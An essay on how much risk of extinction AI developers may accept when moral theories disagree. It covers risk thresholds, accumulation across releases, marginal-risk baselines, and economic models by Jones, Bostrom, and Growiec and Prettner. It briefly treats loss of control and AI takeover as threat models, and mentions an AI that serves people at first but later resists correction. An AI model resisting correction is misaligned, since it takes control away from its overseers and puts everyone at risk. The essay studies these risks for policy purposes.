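# How much catastrophe risk AI developers may accept when moral theories disagree

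## What an acceptable-risk limit is and why moral theories disagree about it

An acceptable-risk limit is the highest probability of a stated harm at which someone may still go ahead with an activity. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set such limits for decades. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, face the question of what risk is acceptable whenever they decide whether to release a new model. Release can bring large benefits, such as faster medical research and cheap expert help for millions of people. It may also carry a small or unknown chance of killing a very large number of people, because somebody uses the model to build a biological weapon or because humans lose control of the system. The worst case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

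A developer that releases a model accepts some risk, whether or not anyone writes a number down. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. There is no agreed ethical standard for deciding whether that is too much. For extinction, the acceptable risk ranges from almost none to more than one chance in four, depending on the moral theory.

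### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), compares the decision to release an AI model to a taxi ride. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström sees a similar choice facing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in August 2025, before the release of GPT-5. In both cases, someone must weigh a benefit against a possible outcome many orders of magnitude worse.

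He also lists three differences between the cases, all of which he thinks give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The passenger knows the probability of a crash, while nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model. Both the benefit and the possible harm are far larger in the AI case, where the benefit is a product useful to millions rather than the five minutes, and eight billion lives are at risk rather than four. The taxi driver also asks the passenger, whereas Altman does not ask the people he puts at risk.

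The point about stakes is the weakest of these. The passenger refuses largely because saving five minutes matters so little. Suppose everyone in the car has forty years left to live. A 1% chance of death takes nearly five months off each person's expected life, so saving five minutes would make up for the risk only if the risk fell to about one in four million. Now suppose that a passenger is dying and the only cure is on the far side of the bridge. A 1% risk then seems well worth taking, and patients accept surgery at worse odds. The example therefore shows that 1% is far too much risk for a trivial gain, but not how much is too much for a very large one.

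A limit of zero is no use either. Häggström would not object to an action with a fatal risk of 10<sup>-30</sup>, since even crossing a street is more likely than that to start a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. The acceptable limit must therefore be higher. A release with a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he does not treat this figure as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply very small probabilities by very large harms.

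### Risk limits and capability thresholds

A risk limit for an AI release specifies a harm and the highest acceptable probability of that harm. Writers on AI governance usually call this a risk threshold. One form that Koessler and colleagues suggest limits how many percentage points a release may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals use the system to cause a given amount of economic damage. This increase is the marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what would exist without it.

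A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers further safeguards or a halt, and developers use it in place of a stated probability. An example would be the ability to give workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The danger from that ability also depends on how many people would want to misuse it, what means they have, and how well society has prepared.

Koessler and colleagues call risk limits "more principled" because a limit refers directly to the harm people care about, whereas a capability threshold refers to a proxy and may catch harmless models or miss dangerous ones. They add that expressing cyber and biological risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company allocate its safety effort consistently, although they concede that risk estimates alone could do this. They also argue that a limit fixed in advance ties the estimate to a decision,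 which makes it harder for a company to conclude afterwards that whatever risk its assessors found is fine. Finally, they say a limit leaves developers free to find better safeguards, whereas a detailed rule might lock in poor ones.

Their main worry is that nobody can estimate the risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about possible attackers. A strict limit also rewards a company for producing a low estimate. Because AI has so many uses, a regulator would have to specify which of its effects the limit covers. Someone would also have to settle hard moral questions, such as how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the evidence is thin.

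Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies set risk limits, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. For now, the limits should inform decisions without determining them. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set the limits eventually. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers still mostly use capability thresholds, and lists tying acceptance criteria to actual harms as an unsolved problem.

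Poor risk estimates are a good reason to distrust a company that announces its model is under the limit, but a much weaker reason to go without a limit. Anyone who sets a capability threshold at a particular level of ability is already guessing how much risk that level brings and how much is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues similarly reply that companies implicitly answer the moral questions every time they deploy a model. They also observe that choosing one type of acceptance criterion over another may reflect an ethical viewpoint that people seldom make explicit, and that risk limits may draw most strongly on the principle of utility, which focuses on outcomes and general welfare.

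### The Faust parameter

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, put a number on his own tolerance in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023. He defined someone's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

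Häggström uses the term more broadly, to mean the extinction risk below which a person would see no sufficient reason to halt AI development. He counts AI's help against other threats to humanity among the benefits. Aaronson also hoped for such help, but his definition mentions only knowledge. The difference matters because someone who would accept a 2% risk to learn why the universe exists might well refuse the same risk for an AI that is better at office work.

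Some readers made a different mistake and took the 2% for a forecast. In March 2023, Aaronson pointed out in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had only said what risk he would tolerate. He then gave a forecast that happened to be the same number, about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central role in saving humanity, and favoured continuing with "extreme caution". A release decision needs both an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with, and people can agree on one while disagreeing on the other.

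Häggström does not give an exact value for his own Faust parameter, but he places it far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He accepts that others may dispute this estimate, but wants developers to bear the burden of showing that the risk is small. He also warns against applying a figure like 2% separately to each new model, because the risks add up across releases.

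Another problem with using anyone's Faust parameter as a developer's limit is that it is the risk one person would accept, and most of the people who would die in the catastrophe have not agreed to any risk. A developer needs moral reasons to justify a limit to them, but moral theories conflict.

### Being unsure about morality

Suppose Alice has £20. She could spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal, or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. In this example from *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020), Alice knows every relevant fact about what the money could do. She may still not know whether she has to give it away, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. This is moral uncertainty, which means being unsure which moral theory is correct.

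Alice's credence in a moral theory is her degree of belief in it, between 0 and 1. She might have a credence of 0.7 in a view on which she may spend her money as she likes, and 0.3 in a view on which she must help the children. An option's choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory supports choosing it. The meal might be slightly more choiceworthy than the nets on the first view, but far less choiceworthy on the second.

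Alice goes out to dinner if she follows the likelier theory, but she may give the money away if she also considers how much is at stake on each theory. To do that, she has to compare a difference in value on one theory with a difference in value on another, and philosophers dispute whether such intertheoretic comparisons make sense. One method that depends on them is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is its choiceworthiness averaged over the theories, weighted by her credence in each. Another method is to imagine a moral parliament, in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. For an AI release, a theory's stakes are the difference in value, on that theory, between the release going well and ending in catastrophe.

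Uncertainty about facts is a different matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. If relief is worth 90, a cure 100 and death −100, drug A has an expected value of 90, and drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows it is not the best of the three.

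Jill knows what matters but lacks a fact that a laboratory test could supply. Alice is unsure what matters, so no test would help her. A developer may be in both positions at once. Better evaluations of a model might narrow down the probability of catastrophe, but they could not show whether the loss of people not yet born should count.

### Four families of theory

Theories about the welfare of living people often rest on a person-affecting view, which counts only what is better or worse for people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would cut short about eight billion lives. But the view can also justify a sizeable risk if releasing an AI system might cure diseases that would otherwise kill those same people.

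Other theories extend impartial concern to all future beings, perhaps including digital minds. Under these theories, the harm of extinction includes the loss of every later generation, so even a small probability of it matters a great deal. This does not always make the limit stricter, because the benefit to those generations would also count in favor of a release that protected humanity from other threats.

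Theories of rights hold that people have claims against being killed that a larger total of benefits does not override. These theories are hard to apply to risk because, as *Absolutist AI* (2023) explains, a duty not to kill does not specify how much risk of killing is permissible. If the duty forbids only acts that are certain to kill, it allows enormous risks, but if it forbids any risk, it rules out small risks that seem plainly permissible.

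Under contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon did most to develop, an act is acceptable only if no one affected could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Small benefits to many people do not simply add up until they outweigh one person's serious complaint. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) quotes a related test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage".

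Most of these disagreements do not show up in the taxi example. The people who would die are the same people who would gain the five minutes, the driver asks them first, and all four families of moral theory can agree that he should wait. With an AI release, the gains may go largely to some people while everyone bears the risk, including people who never agreed to it and people who do not exist yet.

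### How far existing work joins the two subjects

Van de Poel finds that writers on acceptable risk have hardly discussed moral uncertainty. His own work comes closest to addressing how much risk AI developers may accept when moral theories disagree, though his example is a pandemic lockdown and he doesn't mention AI. An imagined decision-maker has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism, 0.5 in a theory of social justice and 0.2 in a libertarian theory. With one set of invented scores, changing only the rule for combining the theories changes which option is favoured. Maximising expected choiceworthiness favours a full lockdown, a variant that uses only each theory's ranking of the options favours a partial one, and a rule that avoids the worst assessment any theory gives favours no lockdown.

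Van de Poel rejects expected choiceworthiness, partly because he doubts that moral theories can be compared and partly because an official who cites a weighted average gives the public no moral reason for the decision. He prefers deliberation that treats the theories as sources of complementary reasons. This may suit a government with time to explain its decisions, but it doesn't give developers a number to compare with a risk estimate.

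Several other works address part of the problem. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) uses moral uncertainty to design how an AI system should make decisions, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) uses it to examine how people should treat AI systems that might have interests. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* includes normative uncertainty in a survey of how to evaluate extinction risks. Häggström discusses limits for AI directly, as do Koessler and colleagues, but neither work assigns credences to moral theories. No published paper seems to derive a numerical risk limit for releasing an AI model from credences in moral theories, though one may exist because the literature is growing quickly. Deriving such a limit requires stipulating at least some of the credences and stakes.

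## Stating the risk that is to be limited

A developer's promise to keep the risk of catastrophe below 1% can be strict or very loose, so it means little until the developer specifies its terms. The developer needs to say which harm the limit covers and over what period, whether the 1% applies to one release or all of them, and whose actions count as causes. It also needs to say what would happen if it did not release the model.

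### Harm, period and cause

A limit on a narrow category of harm should be stricter than a limit on a broad one, because the narrow category is only part of the total. US rocket launches once had to meet three separate limits of 30 in a million, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. As Koessler and colleagues recount, the industry then switched to one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which barely changed the total risk permitted. AI developers tend to judge biological, cyber and other risks one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' safety frameworks often have no explicit rule for combining these judgments, so a model could pass every test and still pose too much total risk.

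The size of the harm makes a much bigger difference. The UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people has an expected toll of 10 deaths, while a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million.

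Aviation regulators set risk limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a twelve-month period might fit the business calendar. But they note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the attack would fall outside that period. The limit may also have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since companies offer their models globally.

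For causation, they start from the legal test of whether the harm would have occurred without the model. They suggest that a limit might then count only fairly direct effects, such as an attack by someone using the model, and leave out the harm to workers whom AI displaces. The test can fail when several models contribute to the same harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the case of a worker who has spent time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts would hold all five owners liable, and an AI limit needs a similar rule to cover harms that several companies make possible.

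### How risk accumulates over releases

A short calculation shows how quickly the 2% per model that Häggström warns about would add up. Suppose that every release has a 2% chance of causing extinction, given that no earlier release has done so. The chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98<sup>35</sup>, or about 49%, and the chance of extinction is therefore

1 − 0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 51%.

If the whole industry released one such model a month, it would get there in just under three years.

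This calculation assumes that the risk is 2% each time. If the danger depended entirely on one unknown fact, such as whether the usual methods of controlling AI systems work at all, surviving the first release would show that they do, and the total risk would stay at 2%. The total is probably somewhere between these two cases, because surviving one release is some evidence that the next will be safe, but the next model is usually more capable and puts more strain on the same methods.

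A developer can also work backwards from a total, or risk budget. If the budget is *B* and there will be *n* releases with equal risks, each may have a risk of at most

1 − (1 − *B*)<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

which is close to *B*/*n* when *B* is small. A budget of 2% over 35 releases allows about 0.058% each, or one in 1,700. The weak point is *n*, which nobody knows in advance. If there turn out to be 70 releases at that level, the total comes to almost 4%. A developer could avoid having to forecast *n* by letting each release use half of whatever budget remains, so that the first gets 1%, the second 0.5% and so on. The total would then never pass 2%, but the tenth release would have to make do with about 0.002%, even though later models may well be the most useful.

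### Dividing a budget among companies

If five companies each take the full 2% for themselves, the combined risk is about 9.6%. Keeping the overall risk to 2% means dividing it among them, and every simple way of dividing it has a flaw. Giving each company an equal share treats a firm with one minor product the same as a firm whose models cure diseases. Giving each release an equal share rewards companies for releasing more often. Under either rule, the existing companies could use up the 2% before a newcomer arrives.

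Space agencies have tried dividing up a limit on total risk. In 1969 COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, agreed that the chance of contaminating a planet with microbes from Earth should be no more than one in 1,000 over the whole period of biological exploration. Different nations received fractions of that limit. A forecast from the time, quoted in the National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006), put the number of flights towards Mars at 64. If those flights had shared the limit equally, each would have been allowed about a one in 64,000 chance of contamination.

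The scheme depended on every spacefaring nation following it. *Planetary Contamination II* argued that COSPAR's recommendations and American policy should change to account for what the Soviet Union was actually doing on its missions to Mars and Venus. The estimates were also very poor. According to the National Research Council, estimates of the chance that Earth microbes would grow on Mars varied by as much as ten orders of magnitude between 1964 and 1978. In 1984 COSPAR replaced the probabilities central to its policy with categories of mission, each with its own precautions. AI developers who rely on capability thresholds have made a similar choice, for similar reasons.

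AI companies have no equivalent of COSPAR to assign each of them a share of a risk budget. *CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget for AI, but divides it among the components of a system rather than among competing companies.

### Absolute, residual and marginal risk

Suppose terrorists have a 1% chance of starting a deadly pandemic next year without help from AI. Releasing a new model would raise the chance to 3% without safeguards, or to 1.4% with them. These invented figures show how one release can have several "risks". The absolute risk is the total chance of the harm. Risk managers call its level before safeguards the inherent risk, here 3%, and its level after safeguards the residual risk, here 1.4%. The marginal risk is the difference from a baseline. If the baseline is a world without AI, the model with safeguards has a marginal risk of 0.4 percentage points.

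Koessler and colleagues think that a limit should usually refer to marginal risk when AI worsens an existing danger. They add that the increase should be stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. By contrast, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no pre-AI baseline, so the marginal risk of the first dangerous model is the whole risk.

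Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines: some compare a model with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. They warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which baselines move and absolute risk rises undetected across the industry. In the pandemic example, ten successive models, each measured against the previous one, could each add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic. That chance would rise from 1% to 5% without any developer reporting a marginal risk above 0.4 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk could even grow exponentially if developers keep using existing models as the baseline.

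Competitors' models are the most worrying baseline for measuring marginal risk. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of them referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors. They remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by arguing that a competitor had caused more deaths. They also point out that if one risky model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, a second such model could double the probability. This assumes that the two models would fail largely independently. If the same unknown fact determined whether each model failed, the total probability would stay near 1%.

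A fixed baseline avoids this drift but has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum objects that it could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still recommends comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with the tools already available. But it acknowledges that a comparison at the time of release does not settle how much harm will follow, partly because users can later weaken a model's safety training. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to at least state which kind of baseline they are using. That would help outsiders interpret the reports, but it would not stop total risk from rising.

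Marginal risk can mislead even when everyone uses the same baseline. *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum post, suggests that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter disagrees, starting from a case in which three developers each have an independent 80% risk. If the risk is of causing a catastrophe, the total is 1 − 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 99.2%. Removing one developer lowers it only to 96%, so each developer's marginal risk is 3.2 points, about a thirtieth of the total. All three could meet a marginal limit of 5 points while catastrophe was almost certain. When the risks are small, the marginal contributions nearly add up to the total and this problem disappears.

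### The alternative to releasing

The choice of alternative also changes what a moral theory permits. Take a theory that judges an option by its expected value, and let *G* be the value of a release that goes well, *C* the value of catastrophe and *A* the value of the alternative. The theory permits a release with a probability *p* of catastrophe if (1 − *p*)*G* + *pC* is at least *A*, which means that

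*p* ≤ (*G* − *A*) / (*G* − *C*).

The bottom of the fraction is the theory's stakes. The top is how much better a successful release is than the alternative.

If *C* is worth 0, *G* is worth 100 and a world that never gets the model is worth 80, then a developer whose only alternative is never to release may accept a risk of up to 20%. If the developer could instead wait ten years, safety research would bring the risk down to 1%, but going without the benefits in the meantime would take 2 points off the good outcome. Waiting would then be worth 98 × 0.99, or about 97, so the limit would drop to about 3%. If a rival is about to release an equally useful model with a 30% risk, letting the rival go first is worth 70, so the limit rises to 30%, provided that releasing first would stop the rival.

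The figures are again invented, and all three cases use the same moral theory. A developer that can wait should use the 3% limit, because being better than never having the model does not justify a release if waiting would be better still. One percentage point of that risk would remain even after the delay, so the limit on marginal risk is about 2 points, which equals what would be lost by waiting.

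The formula also suggests a better way to divide a risk budget. Under a given theory, the limit for each release is proportional to the benefit that release adds. If one model provides a tenth of the total benefit of frontier AI, it may use about a tenth of the total budget. A theory that permits a very large risk for all of AI's benefits therefore does not permit the same risk for a single product.

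### One risk in different units

Häggström's one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, with its expected toll of 8,000, can take several other forms.

| Unit | Equivalent figure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Per release | 1 in a million | |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | Everyone alive dies |
| Per person | 1 in a million | Everyone alive dies |
| Per year | 1 in 10 million, or 800 expected deaths | The risk is spread evenly over ten years |
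| For 35 releases | 35 in a million, or 280,000 expected deaths | Every release has the same risk |

Some of these units don't show what kind of disaster is at stake. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing 80 million random people also has an expected toll of 8,000 and gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying, but humanity would survive that disaster. Regulators often partly address this by setting one limit for the risk to an individual and another for events that kill many people at once. For extinction, it is safer to state the probability and the harm separately, and to calculate expected deaths only when a theory needs them.

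### A working specification

Moral theories can disagree about a limit only if the limit applies to the same risk under each theory. The choices below stipulate what that risk is, and other choices would be reasonable.

- Harm: human extinction, including the deaths of about eight billion living people.
- Period: ten years from each release, which leaves time for slow routes to disaster.
- Count: a total for all companies' frontier releases, with a share for each release.
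- Cause: misuse or loss of control that would not have led to extinction but for these models, with their safeguards in place.
- Alternative: the best option open to the developer, named each time, with its own risk included in its value.

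## How much risk theories about the welfare of living people allow

A person-affecting view can justify a considerable risk of extinction because everyone alive today will die anyway, most within several decades, and AI might make their remaining lives much longer or better. Published models of this trade-off give values for the highest acceptable risk as far apart as 0.28% and 97%, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions.

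### Jones's cutoff

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper whose final version came out in 2024, imagines a planner who wants to maximise the population's total welfare and must decide whether to use a powerful AI. With probability δ, the AI kills everyone at once. Otherwise the economy grows faster, and people may also live longer. Being dead counts as zero, so using the AI has an expected value of (1 − δ) × U(with AI), where U(with AI) is total welfare if the AI works. The planner should use it if this is more than U(without AI), which means that δ must be below

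δ∗ = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

This is the earlier formula for a release's risk limit, with the value of catastrophe set to zero. For instance, if a working AI would make the future 25% better, the planner may accept up to a 20% risk of catastrophe.

To calculate the two totals, Jones needs to know how much people value being alive compared with being richer. He uses a typical figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left. That is $250,000 per year of life, about six times the $40,000 the average American consumes in a year.

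He also needs a curvature parameter, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so welfare can rise without limit. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and the additions shrink fast enough that welfare has an upper limit. For example, if γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, a year of life at consumption *c* is worth 7 − 1/*c*, which is 6 today. Doubling consumption raises it to 6.5 and doubling again raises it to 6.75, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7.

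Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. A working AI raises growth to 10% or, in a more extreme case, makes consumption infinite immediately. It may also halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. These assumptions give the planner the following limits.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
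|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large literature in economics focuses on values above 1.

### Why longer life matters more than wealth

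For γ = 2, using the units above and Jones's discounting of the future, the world without AI has a total value of 325. Raising growth to 10% brings the total to 341.7, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Infinite consumption would bring the total only to 350, because people already have most of the benefit that wealth can give them, and ordinary growth would provide much of the rest.

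Halving the death rate adds whole years of life, each worth at least 6, instead of making existing years slightly better. If the death rate halved and growth stayed at 2%, the total would be about 438, which would justify a risk of 26%. Adding faster growth raises that limit by only three percentage points. Jones says that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both change the chance of being alive. The value of extra consumption, by contrast, depends on the utility curve.

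In a simpler model from the same paper, the danger continues for as long as the AI runs. Each year of use adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The planner should stop when the expected harm from a 1% risk of extinction equals the benefit of 10% more consumption. This happens when the value of a year of life has risen from six years' consumption to ten. With γ = 1, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and there is a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it takes four and a half years, during which consumption rises 57% and the chance of extinction is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the planner should never start, even with γ = 1. Poorer people would accept more risk because they have more to gain from each extra dollar.

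Jones's planner also counts people born later, so the model is not purely person-affecting. But the formula uses the birth rate only to reduce the rate at which the planner discounts future welfare, and Jones sets the resulting net rate at 1%. A planner who ignored births and discounted at 1% would get the same table. If the 1% came from a discount rate of 2% and a birth rate of 1%, ignoring births would lower the 29% limit to about 22%.

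### Bostrom's comparison of lifespans

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the welfare of people alive now. He compares launching superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find ways to prevent most of those deaths.

His simplest model gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence, since life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

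(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. If a successful launch would give people 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 33%. It rises to 67% if those 60 years would also be twice as good as life now.

At a 97% risk, the launch stops raising life expectancy. Bostrom does not conclude that this risk is acceptable, and he cautions that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". The simple model also treats 1,400 years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40, but he observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

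He therefore adds a curvature parameter for years of life, taken from health economics research. With his middle value of 0.26, someone would accept at most about a 40% chance of death to double their remaining life. The 60-year limit falls from 33% to 26%, but the 1,400-year limit falls only from 97% to 93%, because the gain is so large. Discounting has a stronger effect. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the 1,400-year limit falls from 97% to about 44%, since most of the extra years are centuries away.

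### Waiting for a safer launch

These limits apply when the only alternative is never to use the AI. Jones notes that it may be better to delay until the risk can't be reduced further, and that calculations like his apply only at that point. Bostrom models this delay. Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but some people who might have lived for centuries will die before the launch.

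Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Rearranging his formula for the best launch date shows that launching now is best only if the risk is at most

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

With a discount rate, the bottom of the fraction increases by that rate. Bostrom's death rates, 1/40 and 1/1,400, give these limits:

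| Yearly fall in the risk | Limit without discounting | Limit with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 44% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

When safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, even an AI that abolished death could not raise the limit much above 19%. A planner facing a higher risk should wait until it falls to the limit. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a wait of 9.4 years for a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. Faster progress shortens the wait because the work is done sooner. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

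Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because researchers can then study the actual system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and slowly after that. The best pause at that stage is often between a few months and a few years, so he recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, the best plan is to launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Medical advances that don't depend on superintelligence would also justify a longer wait. In one scenario with an 80% risk at the start of the pause, the best wait rises from about 6 years to 18 if the death rate has already fallen to the level superintelligence would achieve.

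The model probably overstates how much people lose by waiting. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives people an average of 40 remaining years. The current rate is lower because most people are not yet old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. Using 0.8% for the near term lowers the 19% limit to about 6%, and the 3.4% limit to about 1%.

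### Whose lives count for more

The interests of young and old people also conflict, which an average conceals. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the yearly risk of death that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Hurrying would not increase her expected lifespan, so on that measure she should prefer a year's delay if it lowers the risk of catastrophe at all. For someone with a 10% chance of dying each year, the same formula gives a limit of about 48% when safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year.

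Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that their view favours an earlier launch than simply adding up everyone's welfare would. People who are poor, sick or old have less to lose if the launch goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them do not have time to wait.

This argument depends on who counts as badly off. If people who have had few years of life are the worst off, priority goes to the young, who have reason to wait. Bostrom rejects this view. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, when there is only one dose of the treatment, and he thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it. He also considers the idea that a life is complete at about 70. This idea would favour much longer delays, because an early launch could deprive the young of a normal lifespan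 and offer them little of value in return.

He replies that old age seems less worth having largely because of illness and loneliness, much of which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that people still value life after 70, but it hardly shows that a person's thousandth year would matter as much as their thirtieth.

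### Why another model gives 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far stricter limit with a model much like Jones's. Their planner compares a world that grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI takes over and either kills everyone immediately or raises growth to 30%. With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One sentence in the April 2026 version gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and discussion both give 0.28%.) The limit is 45% with a curvature of 1, and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

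Most of the gap comes from using different values for a year of life. Jones bases this value on existing estimates for Americans. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at bare subsistence to zero and derive the value of life from how far consumption exceeds that level. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million. People would already have more than 99% of the welfare that unlimited wealth could give them, so taking the risk could add almost nothing to their welfare.

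The model also leaves out longer lives. Growiec and Prettner note that AI might reduce other threats to human survival, which would favour taking the risk, but might also make those threats worse. Changing their assumptions one at a time gives the following limits, all with a curvature of 1.5 and growth of 30%.

| Version of Growiec and Prettner's model | Limit |
|---|---|
| As published | 0.28% |
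| A year of life is worth six years' consumption | 16% |
| AI lowers the yearly death rate by half a percentage point | 17% |
| Both changes | 30% |

Jones's value for a year of life is easier to believe. In this model it implies a subsistence level of about $2,500 a year for someone who consumes $40,000. But figures like his usually come from how people treat small risks of death, such as those of a dangerous job, and may be a poor guide to how they would treat a large one. Growiec and Prettner themselves warn that nobody knows whether the curvature that fits how people spread their spending over time is also the right one for deciding how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

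Growiec and Prettner's planner discounts the future, so it accepts a higher risk of extinction the later it would happen. The planner would accept about a 1.2% chance that an AI serves people well at first but resists later correction, causing extinction after 50 years. Someone who counted only people alive now would also worry less about a delayed extinction, because many of those people would have died by then.

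### Extinction and individual deaths

In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. He adds that many people would not treat the two alike, and that their view could lead to stricter limits. Bostrom similarly notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. His simple model therefore implies that a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would be about as good as no launch. If it killed 96%, it would be an improvement, though hardly anyone would agree to such a launch.

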